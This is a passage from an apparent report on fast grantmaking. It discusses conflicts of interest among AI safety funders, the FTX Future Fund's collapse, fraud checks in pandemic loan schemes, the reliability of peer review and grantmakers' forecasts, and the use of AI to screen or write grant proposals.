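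The funders also overlap. The three judges of the grantmaking.ai round are Manifund regrantors, AISTOF's manager is one of SFF's Speculators, and Habryka helped to run the LTFF before starting Lightcone Commons. This makes it easy for a funder to find out who else will pay, since it may take only one message. But an applicant who approaches five of these funds does not get five independent judgements, because if one well-connected person has a low opinion of the applicant, the others may hear it before they read the application.

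The LTFF tried to address one conflict of interest when it moved its money to Lightcone Commons, because Habryka was involved in both. Lightcone agreed to waive its 5% fee. A reader welcomed the waiver but thought it missed the larger problem that, in such a small field, much of the money will go to friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers. Manifund's public list helps a little, because donors can see the notes in which two regrantors who gave to Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed their connections to it.

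Familiarity with an applicant is a reasonable shortcut for judging competence. It is a much weaker guide to whether the applicant needs the grant, and may even mislead, because people with many friends among funders are probably more likely than strangers with the same deadline to find money elsewhere in time. A fund could use its network to check plans and references, and still set aside part of its budget for people it has never funded.

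A related complaint is that AI safety funders don't write down how they score applications. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group in Washington objected that several large funders had rejected it with letters that praised its work but gave no scores or benchmarks. The group then closed for lack of money. Its head had previously helped to run public grants for homelessness services. A panel scored those applications on a fixed points scale, with up to eight points for providing as many flats as promised, for example, and published the totals. If the advocacy group had known the funders' standard in advance, it could have changed its plans or never started.

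One grantmaker defended the lack of published targets by warning that groups would focus on earning points. If meetings with congressional staff earned a higher score, for example, an advocacy group could hold many meetings that achieved nothing. Coefficient Giving has published a list of considerations, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighs them as a whole. The LTFF's managers, by contrast, each scored an application from −5 to +5, deciding for themselves what each score meant. The fund paid if the average passed a threshold, which had risen to 2.9 when the fund last described the system.

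The critic had just lost funding, and a polite rejection letter is poor evidence of what a funder wrote down internally. Homelessness services are also easier to score than a new line of research, because they deliver much the same thing every year and someone can count the beds. So the case for scoring the quality of AI safety projects by points is fairly weak, though a funder could still tell applicants which concern led to the decision.

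The case is much stronger for necessity, because the evidence looks similar across projects. A funder can score a dated notice, a bank balance, a list of pending applications and the names of funders who refused in a few minutes each, and an applicant can't easily fake another funder's refusal. Publishing the list of accepted evidence would also help people without contacts, who now have to guess which documents would convince a funder.

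## When money moved fast and checks failed: the FTX Future Fund and pandemic business loans

A bank balance or another funder's refusal can help a fund judge whether a group needs money, but not whether the group exists or whether the fund's own donor can pay what the fund has promised. In 2022 the Future Fund, which had quickly approved hundreds of grants, closed within days when its donor's company, FTX, failed. In 2020 Britain and the United States lent to millions of small firms with few checks and lost billions to fraud.

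### How the Future Fund chose its grants

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI safety. According to the launch announcement, the fund's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. EA Forum's *Future Fund* records that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion.

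Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, described the first four months:

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Usual decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69, from over 1,700 applications | About $26 million | About two weeks |
| Regrantors with their own budgets | 168 | About $31 million | Within 72 hours |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | About $73 million | Not stated |

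About 12% of open-call applications took longer, mostly because they were complex, large or in unfamiliar fields. First reviewers gave a fifth of the applications at least six points out of ten, and these led to roughly 61 of the 69 grants. Another quarter scored between four and six and led to only about five grants. Staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases, and the call took them about twice as long as they had hoped. They could probably have rejected most of the middle group quickly and lost few grants.

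The fund had more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened their recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community. One regrantor wanted to pay a law graduate to work on biosecurity policy, but the graduate had a pending offer from a law firm. Staff approved the grant within 24 hours, and the graduate took it. The rival offer is good evidence that this decision had a deadline.

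The fund did less to find out whether anyone else would pay for a project. More than half its money went to the 25 projects that staff found themselves, though staff had expected from the start that the best of these would mostly get funded anyway. After the open call, staff concluded that the application form should have asked more about applicants' existing funding and pending applications, which would have added minutes to a two-week process.

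One regrantor praised the staff for being quick but cautious when necessary. Some applicants had a worse experience. In July, more than three months after the deadline, one asked whether silence meant rejection. The confirmation had come from an automated account, so the applicant had no address to write to. Another reader doubted that three weeks was long enough for people outside the field, with full-time jobs, to develop a fundable idea. Most of the applications that interested the fund came from people already in its field, so the short window may have saved time but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

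The fund also said little about individual decisions at first. A commenter on *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022) accepted the reasons for this but warned that it made the public more likely to misunderstand what FTX was doing.

### When the donor failed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that the company no longer had. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's staff resigned in the week of the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

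Fast approval did not help those grantees unless the money also arrived quickly. A grantee who waited two months for a decision and then received the full sum was better off than one who was approved in three days and agreed to be paid in instalments.

Even grants that had already been paid were at risk. When a company goes bankrupt, its managers can try to recover some of the payments it made beforehand, so that creditors can share them. FTX's new managers asked recipients of its donations to return them. In 2023, Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

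Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited requests for emergency help from groups that the collapse had left short of money (Stern, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*). These groups could prove part of their case unusually easily, because an award letter showed what they had expected to receive and everyone knew the money was not coming. Funders still had to ask how long each group could last and which other donors it had approached, since all the groups were looking for help in the same weeks.

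It also had to check whether a group might need to repay FTX. If a group has $50,000 left and owes the bankrupt company $200,000, a rescue grant of $100,000 could end up with FTX's creditors. A funder could reduce that risk by taking legal advice first or paying salaries month by month.

None of this shows that the Future Fund chose its projects badly. FTX would still have collapsed if staff had spent six months on every decision, and fewer grantees would have been paid by then. There is little evidence on how good their choices were. In June, staff thought few regrants looked wasteful, but it was too early to tell. They planned a more systematic review after October, but the fund closed in November.

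### What a grantee could have checked in a week

A grantee or partner fund would probably not have discovered the fraud. FTX had audited accounts and well-known investors, so the usual enquiries would have reassured them. But they could have seen, without suspecting a crime, that the Future Fund depended on one person's fortune, most of it tied to a young cryptocurrency business.

Within a week, a partner could have asked which legal entity would make the payments and how much of the promised money the foundation already held in its own account. A letter from a bank or accountant confirming the answers might have taken a few days. The partner could also have asked who sat on FTX's board and when it last met. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the court that many of its companies had never held a board meeting.

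A vague answer would have been a reason to treat later instalments as uncertain, though it would not have proved anything. Suppose a group has received $100,000 of a promised $300,000 and signs contracts worth $250,000. If the donor fails, the group owes $150,000 that it does not have. If it had signed contracts only for the money it had received, it would have to stop early but could pay its staff.

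A partner fund faces a similar risk. If it pays half a project's budget and the other half never arrives, the project may close before producing anything. The fund could release its share in stages as the other donor's money reaches the grantee.

An honest donor can also become unable to pay, for example if AI shares crash. A rapid-response fund that keeps its reserve in cash can limit its promises to the money it holds and tell grantees this in the award letter.

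### Britain lends £47 billion on applicants' word

In the spring of 2020, many small British firms had lost most of their income. The government already had a loan scheme for them, but its strict rules had created a backlog. Ministers sped up a new one, the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, partly by removing the usual checks on whether a borrower could afford the loan, according to *Investigation into the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020) by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament.

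Ministers announced the Bounce Back Loan Scheme on 27 April and opened it a week later. Banks and other lenders offered loans of up to £50,000, capped at a quarter of a firm's annual turnover, and aimed to pay within 24 to 48 hours. Applicants declared their own turnover. The government promised to cover the lender's whole loss if a borrower defaulted. The department's most senior official refused to proceed without a formal order from a minister because the plan broke Treasury rules on value for money.

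By the time the scheme closed in March 2021, lenders had made 1.5 million loans worth £47 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021). About a quarter of all British businesses got one. The department had expected total lending of no more than £26 billion.

The first estimate of fraud in the loan scheme came from a sample of 1,067 loans, of which 119 (11%) showed signs of fraud. That rate implied about £4.9 billion across the scheme. Seven months later, after lenders supplied more information, the department's advisers cut the number to 80 loans (7.5%), which would imply about £3.3 billion on the same basis.

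Later government figures are lower because they count only what lenders report. Lenders had flagged £1.1 billion of loans as suspected fraud by July 2022, according to the UK government's *Bounce Back Loan Scheme performance data as at 31 July 2022*. The *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) puts the figure at almost £1.9 billion. The government has repaid lenders £1.6 billion of that.

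These flags probably miss a lot of fraud. Lenders who followed the rules get their money back whether or not they label a failed loan as fraud, so they gain little by investigating. *Default, Fraud, and Fraud Classification in UK COVID-19 Loan Schemes* (Wilson and Kacer, 2026) found 1,904 loans to companies that had been dissolved before the pandemic or set up after the scheme was announced. None of these companies could have qualified, and none repaid. The main banks labelled 14% of these loans as fraud, and newer "challenger" banks only 1.4%.

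The estimates also leave out firms that exaggerated their turnover to get a bigger loan. Officials compared a sample of 10,000 loans with tax records, and 35% of the borrowers they could match appeared to have overstated turnover by at least a quarter. Some may have made honest mistakes, and some will repay, but 7.5% is not an upper limit.

### The checks that came late

When the scheme opened, lenders had to confirm applicants' identities and run standard checks for fraud and money laundering. The British Business Bank, the state-owned bank that managed the scheme, later said that these measures suited a scheme built on self-declaration. Officials added others over the next year, by which time most of the money had gone. The dates and shares below come from the National Audit Office, and the delays are rough estimates for a check that is already running:

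| Check | Introduced | Share of money already lent | Likely delay per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has this firm already borrowed from another lender? | 26 June 2020 | 61% | Seconds |
| Did an inactive company recently change directors? | 15 July 2020 | 69% | Seconds to minutes |
| Does declared turnover match tax records? | 1 January 2021 | 93% | Minutes if records match, days if not |
| Can a borrower close its company to avoid repaying? | 3 March 2021 | 97% | None, because the check comes after payment |

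The department argued that more checks at the start would have slowed the loans. Building the checks would have caused a delay. Lenders had no shared system for spotting duplicates until 53 days after the launch, and many firms could not have waited that long.

But the government could have lent less until the system was ready, for example by limiting each loan to £15,000 in the first weeks and lending the rest after a duplicate check. Someone who applied to three lenders could then have taken £45,000 instead of £150,000, while honest firms would still have had cash within two days. A small first payment on a grant limits losses in the same way.

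The last check in the table would not have delayed any honest borrower. By July 2021, the companies register had blocked about 34,000 companies, which together still owed £1.2 billion, from dissolving. This kept the companies in existence so lenders could pursue them, though it didn't recover the money.

Lenders could also have looked up each company's start and closing dates in the public register. Wilson and Kacer estimate that this would have caught all 1,904 ineligible companies, which borrowed £76 million, at negligible cost. Even at £5 a search, checking a million company loans would have cost £5 million. Searching for companies that had declared themselves dormant would also have helped. Those companies borrowed £297 million, though some of them may be among the 1,904.

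These savings are large compared with the price of a search, but £76 million is about 2% of the £3.3 billion total fraud. A register can show that a company doesn't exist, but not that a real company claimed twice its actual turnover on the form. It also doesn't cover sole traders.

Some lenders already had the information they needed to catch exaggerated turnover, because a bank can see what passes through a customer's account. But according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), lenders were entitled to rely on applicants' declarations and might not have used what they already knew. Checking an existing customer's turnover would have taken a bank minutes.

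Extra time helps only if someone uses it well. Britain's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of idle workers, allowed 72 hours to check each claim, and officials still estimated fraud and error at 8.7%. The National Audit Office warns that the furlough and loan schemes are not fully comparable, but the extra day or two did not eliminate fraud and error.

Wilson and Kacer estimate that the odds of a loan being labelled as fraud were about 160 times higher for Bounce Back Loans than under the older loan scheme, after allowing for differences between borrowers. Under the older scheme, lenders assessed each firm's prospects, usually over several weeks, and bore 20% of any loss. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the checks from the effect of lenders having their own money at risk.

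Lending quickly may still have been right. Wilson and Kacer cite an official evaluation that puts the benefits of the pandemic loan schemes at 3.8 times their costs and estimates that at least 158,000 borrowers could have closed without the loans. That supports paying within days, but it doesn't justify skipping a search that takes seconds.

Recovering the money has been slow. Across all its pandemic schemes, Britain lost an estimated £10.9 billion to fraud and error and has recovered £1.8 billion. By October 2021, the main team investigating large Bounce Back frauds had received more than 2,100 reports but could pursue at most 50 cases a year.

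### Online lenders and suspicious loans in America

The US Paycheck Protection Program lent $793 billion between April 2020 and May 2021, mostly through private lenders. The government forgave a loan if the business spent it on wages and other approved costs. Lenders earned fees of up to 5%, with higher percentages on smaller loans, and bore none of the losses. Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* puts total fees at $38 billion.

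*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) examined loan data for four main warning signs: the business was not registered, several loans went to one home address, reported pay was implausibly high, or the applicant had reported a very different number of jobs to another government programme. About 12% of loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one of these signs. The share was 23% among online lenders, which advertised faster approval than traditional banks.

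Speed alone does not explain the difference. In *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022), Griffin told Congress that Square and Intuit, two online lenders with many existing customers, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans. The rate at online lenders was about four times higher at the end of the programme than at the start, although businesses were probably less desperate for the money by then. Some of the patterns Griffin describes would have been easy to spot, such as 938 loans for crop farming in downtown Chicago, all for $20,000.

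Future Nexus' *Study Blames Fintech for Bad Data in the PPP Program* (2021) reports that the lenders objected strongly, arguing that the warning signs were not proof of fraud, that the data included loans that were never paid out, and that the researchers could not see how many applications lenders had rejected. One bank, Cross River, added that it had served small firms that traditional banks turned away.

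The first objection is right about individual loans, because two honest people can run businesses from the same house, and Griffin accepts that the measures include false positives. The comparison between lenders would mislead only if honest borrowers at online lenders produced more false positives. That is possible, because online lenders served more very small firms, but Griffin and colleagues still found a large gap after accounting for the type of borrower and loan. Rejected applications show that a lender was checking something, but they don't affect the share of approved loans that look suspicious.

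The timing of the fraud is also disputed. NSBA's *SBA Releases Report on Anti-Fraud Measures for PPP, COVID Programs* cites the Small Business Administration, which ran the programme, as saying that 86% of the fraud in its pandemic loans took place in the first nine months. This can be true even if the rate of fraud later rose. For example, if fraud took 5% of $500 billion early on and 20% of $50 billion later, the early losses would still be two and a half times the later ones.

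Better evidence that checks work comes from Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), who in *Screen Now, Save Later?* compared lending as the programme's document requirements varied over time and by loan size. Suspicious lending fell significantly where applicants had to provide more documents. The researchers also point out that paperwork delays payment and can exclude people who deserve help.

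As in Britain, the full set of checks arrived late. By then, the agency had already approved about 66% of the programme's money, according to GAO, the US government's spending watchdog. Samuel Kruger told NPR's Kaste that even in the first weeks the government could have done better by screening applicants against records it already had, such as employers' identification numbers.

### From millions of loans to a few hundred grants

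The fastest useful checks in both countries compared an application with a record that somebody else kept. A fund can do the same in minutes by looking up the organisation in an official register, confirming that the bank account belongs to it, and asking other likely funders whether they are paying for the same work. These checks mainly prevent duplicate payments and payments to impostors, and do little to show whether the project is any good.

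One in ten Bounce Back Loans looked suspicious, but a fund should not assume that fraud rates from pandemic lending apply to its own applicants. Organised criminals targeted the loan schemes because they could collect £50,000 at a time from lenders who would never meet them. Many AI safety applicants have published work, former employers and colleagues whom the fund already knows.

A fund can also make checks that no national scheme could. A 20-minute call about each of 1.5 million borrowers would take 500,000 hours, while calls about 300 grant applicants would take 100 hours, and the fund needs to call only about those it is likely to pay. Programmes that make many small grants to strangers through an online form are more like the loan schemes and need more automatic checks.

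The lesson about incentives applies to programs of any size. American lenders earned more by approving more loans and lost nothing when a loan was fraudulent. The Future Fund paid its regrantors based on both the volume and the quality of their grants. A fund that wants its approvers to ask awkward questions should not pay them by volume, and should record who carried out each check.

Calling references would not have protected anyone from FTX, because many respected people would have vouched for Bankman-Fried in early 2022. When everyone in a small field trusts the same donor, a bank letter showing how much money the fund already holds is more useful than another recommendation.

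## How well reviewers, forecasters and AI systems predict which proposals succeed

Judging whether a project will work takes time, so a fund that decides in days seems bound to lose some accuracy. How much it loses depends on how accurate slower funders are. Most of the evidence comes from scientific peer review, in which experts score written proposals. It suggests that even careful reviewers are poor at predicting which of the good proposals will turn out best.

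### Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality, either in the scores or in the written comments. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

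All 25 were strong applications that the NIH had eventually funded, so the reviewers had only small differences to detect. But in a later experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had rejected, and they still agreed little.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between applications rather than from differences between reviewers or from chance. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

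Averaging several independent reviews cancels out some of the noise. If one review has reliability r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviews:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.25, which is typical of the Norwegian funders, the results are:

| Independent reviewers | Reliability of their average score | Gain from picking the top-scored proposals, compared with knowing the consensus of all possible reviewers |
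|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 87% |

The last column is the square root of the reliability and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. By this measure, a fund that relies on one reader instead of three gets about 70% as much benefit from choosing between proposals. It can avoid most of that loss without taking longer, because three people can read the same application on the same afternoon. Fast Grants similarly had at least three scientists look at each funded application for a few minutes.

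Reading applications more deeply seems to help less. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers with a duty to examine an application in depth disagreed only about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Outside experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more, which the researchers had not expected. Each expert may notice a different problem, so this doesn't show that experts are worse judges. The funders didn't assign reviewers to these roles at random, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of giving reviewers more time.

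*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* seems to contradict these findings, because it reports very high agreement among experts who reviewed proposals for a European fellowship scheme. The difference may lie partly in what the researchers counted as agreement. Reviewers who rate every proposal "very good" agree with each other, but their scores don't help the funder choose. On the Norwegian funders' seven-point scale, reviewers differed from an application's mean score by an average of 0.57 points, but most applications got similar scores, so even small disagreements could change their order.

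### Better scores predict slightly better research

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, compared scores with what the projects later produced. They used NIH records from 1980 to 2008, from which two economists had drawn a more favourable conclusion a year earlier.

Economists studied 137,215 grants funded by the NIH, which ranks applications on a percentile scale where lower is better. Among grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, a score about 10 points worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. The reviewers had therefore noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

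Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds proposals with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

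The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, a score 10 points worse meant about 96 fewer citations on average, but the prediction for a typical grant was off by roughly 600. An agency that makes thousands of grants benefits from a small difference in the average, but a rapid-response fund choosing between two good proposals learns very little from the same difference in scores.

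Both analyses cover only funded projects, so neither can show how well reviewers reject bad proposals. Suppose 80 of every 100 applications would fail and reviewers correctly reject all of them. Even if their scores for the other 20 predicted nothing, the review would still have been very useful. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can generally tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones.

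*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance may explain part of the gap. If two reviewers each approved a fifth of applications at random, the second would reject 80% of the applications the first rejected, but approve only 20% of those the first approved.

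A fund with a few days to decide should therefore spend them looking for serious flaws, not ranking proposals that have none. For this reason, the Future Fund's long debates over borderline applications were probably a poor use of time. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success for many time-critical projects, since a comment on a draft regulation, for example, may change the law without any scientist citing it.

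Trials that randomly assigned applications to fast or slow review would answer the question more directly. But *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* notes that a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of research) found "little empirical evidence on the effects of grant-giving peer review". Evaluations of NSF's small exploratory grants, which staff approved without referees, don't provide that evidence either because they had no comparison group.

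Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify only the top 20% of applications and let the NIH choose among them by lottery. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. A draw takes minutes, and comparing the winners with the losers afterwards would show what the grants achieved. But urgent requests tend to arrive one at a time, and a draw doesn't favour those who need the money most. If several requests arrive in the same week and reviewers find them equally good and urgent, a fund could use a draw to choose among them.

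The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, considered a lottery for its biomedical grants but decided against it. Its staff and partners explain in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) that about 30% of the proposals reaching its reviewers are still immature. The foundation also interviews the best-scored applicants. In 2020 these interviews moved proposals by an average of almost four places in a ranking of twelve. This shows that a conversation can change a funder's mind about a proposal that experts have already scored, but it doesn't prove that the interviews improved the ranking.

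### Grantmakers' predictions about their own grants

Some funders record how likely they think a grantee is to reach particular goals. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has published one of the larger sets of results. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how staff could add predictions to the document recommending a grant. One prediction was that the grantee had a 60% chance of hiring analysts and other support staff within three months. Staff later marked each prediction true or false, often when considering whether to renew the grant.

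By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them. Prieto first checked calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Staff were fairly well calibrated, except when they were almost certain. Only slightly more than half of the eight events they gave more than a 90% chance happened. Events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time.

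Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If half of all grantees meet their goals, someone who always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a funder which grantees to choose. Prieto therefore also used the Brier score, which for a single prediction is:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

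Open Philanthropy's average Brier score was 0.217. A forecaster would score about the same by giving every event either a 68% or a 32% chance and being right 68% of the time about whether it would happen. The staff mostly knew how uncertain to be, so poor calibration accounted for almost none of the gap between their score and a perfect score of zero. But they were only somewhat better than chance at telling which events would happen.

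The staff made most of these predictions in seconds or minutes, and Prieto suggests that doing much better would take significantly more time. A rapid-response fund might not do as well, because the staff had usually spent weeks investigating a grant before making their predictions. The same person also usually made and scored each prediction, and could have chosen easy events or scored unclear results generously. Coefficient Giving reports that its grantmakers still often make such predictions.

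GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise with 198 predictions. Staff were again slightly too confident in both directions. For example, events to which they gave an average chance of 17% happened 25% of the time. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees often underestimated how long things would take. For a time-critical project, a fund should therefore ask for the chance that the work will be finished by the deadline, not just eventually.

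These predictions mostly concern what grantees will do. GiveWell has also started to go back to old grants and estimate how much good they did. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) compares two of its original forecasts with later estimates:

| Grant in Nigeria | Deaths averted, original forecast | Deaths averted, later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, which pays parents small sums to have children vaccinated | 4,300 | 7,900 |
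| Helen Keller Intl, which supports campaigns to give children vitamin A | 2,200 | 450 |

New Incentives did better mainly because enrolling a child cost about $20, half what GiveWell had expected. The vitamin A grant did worse because fewer children lacked the vitamin and more would have received it without the campaigns. The latter is a mistake about the counterfactual, but it concerns the children's other sources of help rather than the charity's other sources of money. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) describes a third grant, to the flour-fortification charity Fortify Health, that also turned out far more cost-effective than expected.

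GiveWell usually investigates for months, yet it misjudged one of these grants by a factor of almost five. Three grants are a small sample, and GiveWell chose the first two partly because they were large or important. The later estimates are also uncertain. Twelve days after publishing the first two reviews, GiveWell found a mistake that had lowered its estimate of the deaths averted by all its funding for New Incentives from about 45,000 to 27,000.

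Large errors don't always lead to bad decisions. GiveWell first estimated that New Incentives was about 11 times as cost-effective as its benchmark of giving people cash, and it now thinks the figure was about 25. It would have made the grant in either case. A fund that doubts its quick estimate should approve the grant if it would still do so with the estimate wrong by half.

The reviews also led GiveWell to conclude that it had talked too little with local officials and experts. A few calls to people in Nigeria could have corrected its view of the vitamin A programme, while more desk research might not have. A fund can make such calls even when it has only a week to decide.

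To measure what it loses by deciding quickly, a fund could ask its staff to record a forecast, on the second day of an investigation, of whether the grantee will meet its goals. For grants that can safely wait, staff would repeat the forecast after the ordinary investigation. If their average Brier score improved only from 0.22 to 0.21, they would have learned little from the extra weeks about whether grantees would meet their goals.

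### AI screening and the decisions people made before

AI systems can read a proposal in minutes, which makes them attractive to a fund with little time. Funders have mostly tested these systems by comparing the systems' choices with those of human reviewers, so the results don't show whether AI can predict which proposals will succeed.

The "la Caixa" Foundation uses three language models to find biomedical proposals that are unlikely to win. It trained them on the full text and review scores of past proposals. If all three models put a proposal in the lowest group, two experienced evaluators look at it, and either can restore it to the competition.

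Before using this system, the foundation ran it secretly alongside its 2022 call and let the normal review decide the grants. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues give the results for that trial and for the live call of 2023. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives them for 2025:

| Call | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Restored by an evaluator | Left out of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
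| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In the trial, the models flagged one proposal that later won a grant, and both evaluators had agreed to reject it. The evaluators also rejected another eventual winner that the models had not flagged. Both projects were unlike those that normally succeed in this competition.

Losing only one winner is better than chance. If about 5% of the 546 proposals won, there were about 27 winners, and removing 86 proposals at random would have eliminated about four of them. But winning only means that the foundation's own panels liked the project. The trial therefore shows that the models can roughly predict the panels' decisions, whether or not those decisions are good.

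In the live calls, nobody can tell whether a rejected proposal would have won. The evaluators overruled the models in more than a third of cases, which suggests that they did not simply accept the recommendations. Of the 35 proposals they restored in 2023, one reached the interviews and none won a grant.

The system saves less work than the table suggests. In 2025 it spared reviewers at least 228 full reviews, three for each of the 76 proposals, but evaluators had to make 244 shorter checks. Several evaluators doubted that this was worthwhile. The foundation has kept the system, however, and CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* (2026) reports that the system removed 78 of 800 proposals in the latest call.

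The foundation's figures also allow a rough check for bias. Across two years of figures, including those in CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* for 2025, about 11.5% of proposals led by women dropped out at this stage, compared with 9% of those led by men. This gap could be due to chance. The models aren't given applicants' names, and an earlier check of the foundation's past reviews found no sign of systematic bias, but the gap is worth monitoring.

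A rapid-response fund would find this system hard to copy. Such a fund has far fewer past applications to train models on, and the models are likely to make errors on unusual projects with sudden deadlines. The foundation's models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, tried a newer approach, using AI agents to rank proposals without training a model on past scores. The lab's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes several agents that reviewed the literature and analysed each proposal. Another agent then made more than a thousand comparisons between pairs of proposals, choosing the stronger one each time and explaining why. The lab turned the results into a ranking with the method that chess organisations use to rate players.

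The lab tested the system on more than 200 applications from four earlier years. The system was as good as the lab's general reviewers at picking out the proposals that the lab had funded. This comparison probably favoured the human reviewers, because a proposal normally had to get onto their shortlist before the lab could fund it. But the AI agents may also have had an unfair advantage if their background research turned up news of past grants. The test could not show whether the rejected proposals would have done better than the funded ones.

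In the lab's current round, the system ranked all the proposals in two days for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. Staff also found the reports useful for choosing specialist reviewers and preparing interview questions. This kind of help may be the best use of AI for a fund with five days to decide. On the first morning, a system could list a plan's possible weaknesses and suggest whom to phone about them. An error would then waste an hour rather than lead the fund to reject a good project.

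### When AI writes the application

The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 research funders in six countries rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, with most of the increase in the last year. The institute thinks applicants' use of AI played a significant part. But Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* quotes the study's authors as saying that nobody can yet tell whether or how AI use caused the changes.

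UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, faces the same pressure. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, its applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, so there are now more than three and a half times as many applications for each grant. UKRI is releasing data on up to 2,000 proposals so that researchers can test whether AI could make reviewing them easier.

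Polished applications may be a bigger problem for a rapid-response fund than a large number of applications. A clear, detailed plan used to be evidence that the applicant had thought hard about the project, because writing one took days. An AI agent can now write one from the applicant's published work and the fund's criteria, with very little effort from the applicant.

Suppose half of all applicants have thought their projects through, and that before AI, 80% of them wrote a clear plan, compared with 20% of the others. A clear plan then meant an 80% chance that the applicant had thought the project through. If AI raises those figures to 95% and 90%, a clear plan means only a 51% chance, so the fund learns almost nothing from it, however many reviewers read it.

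The same applies to an applicant's account of why the project is urgent. An AI system can write a convincing case for urgency as easily as a research plan, so the fund should rely on documents from other people and confirm them with whoever issued them. To judge the plan, the fund can phone the applicant and ask what they would do if the first step failed. An applicant who knows the subject should be able to answer, even if they used AI to improve their English.

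RoRI suggests that funders use AI to check whether an applicant's record fits the claims in the application. This could take minutes, but it favours people with long public records, and RoRI warns against directing even more money to those who have already succeeded. A short paid trial would be fairer to a newcomer if the deadline leaves time for one.

### Predicting whether another funder will pay

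Peer review scores and AI rankings are mainly about quality. A rapid-response fund also needs to predict what other funders will do, and GiveWell tried this on a large scale in March 2025. It asked several groups how much the US government would spend on global health after the aid cuts. The groups included "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, and users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website. GiveWell staff also gave Anthropic's Claude their conversation notes and internal messages and asked it for forecasts.

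| Forecaster | Predicted US spending on global health in 2026, as a share of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Outside experts | 52% |
| Superforecasters | 52% |
| GiveWell staff | 36% |
| Metaculus users | 71% |
| Claude, using GiveWell's notes | 68% |

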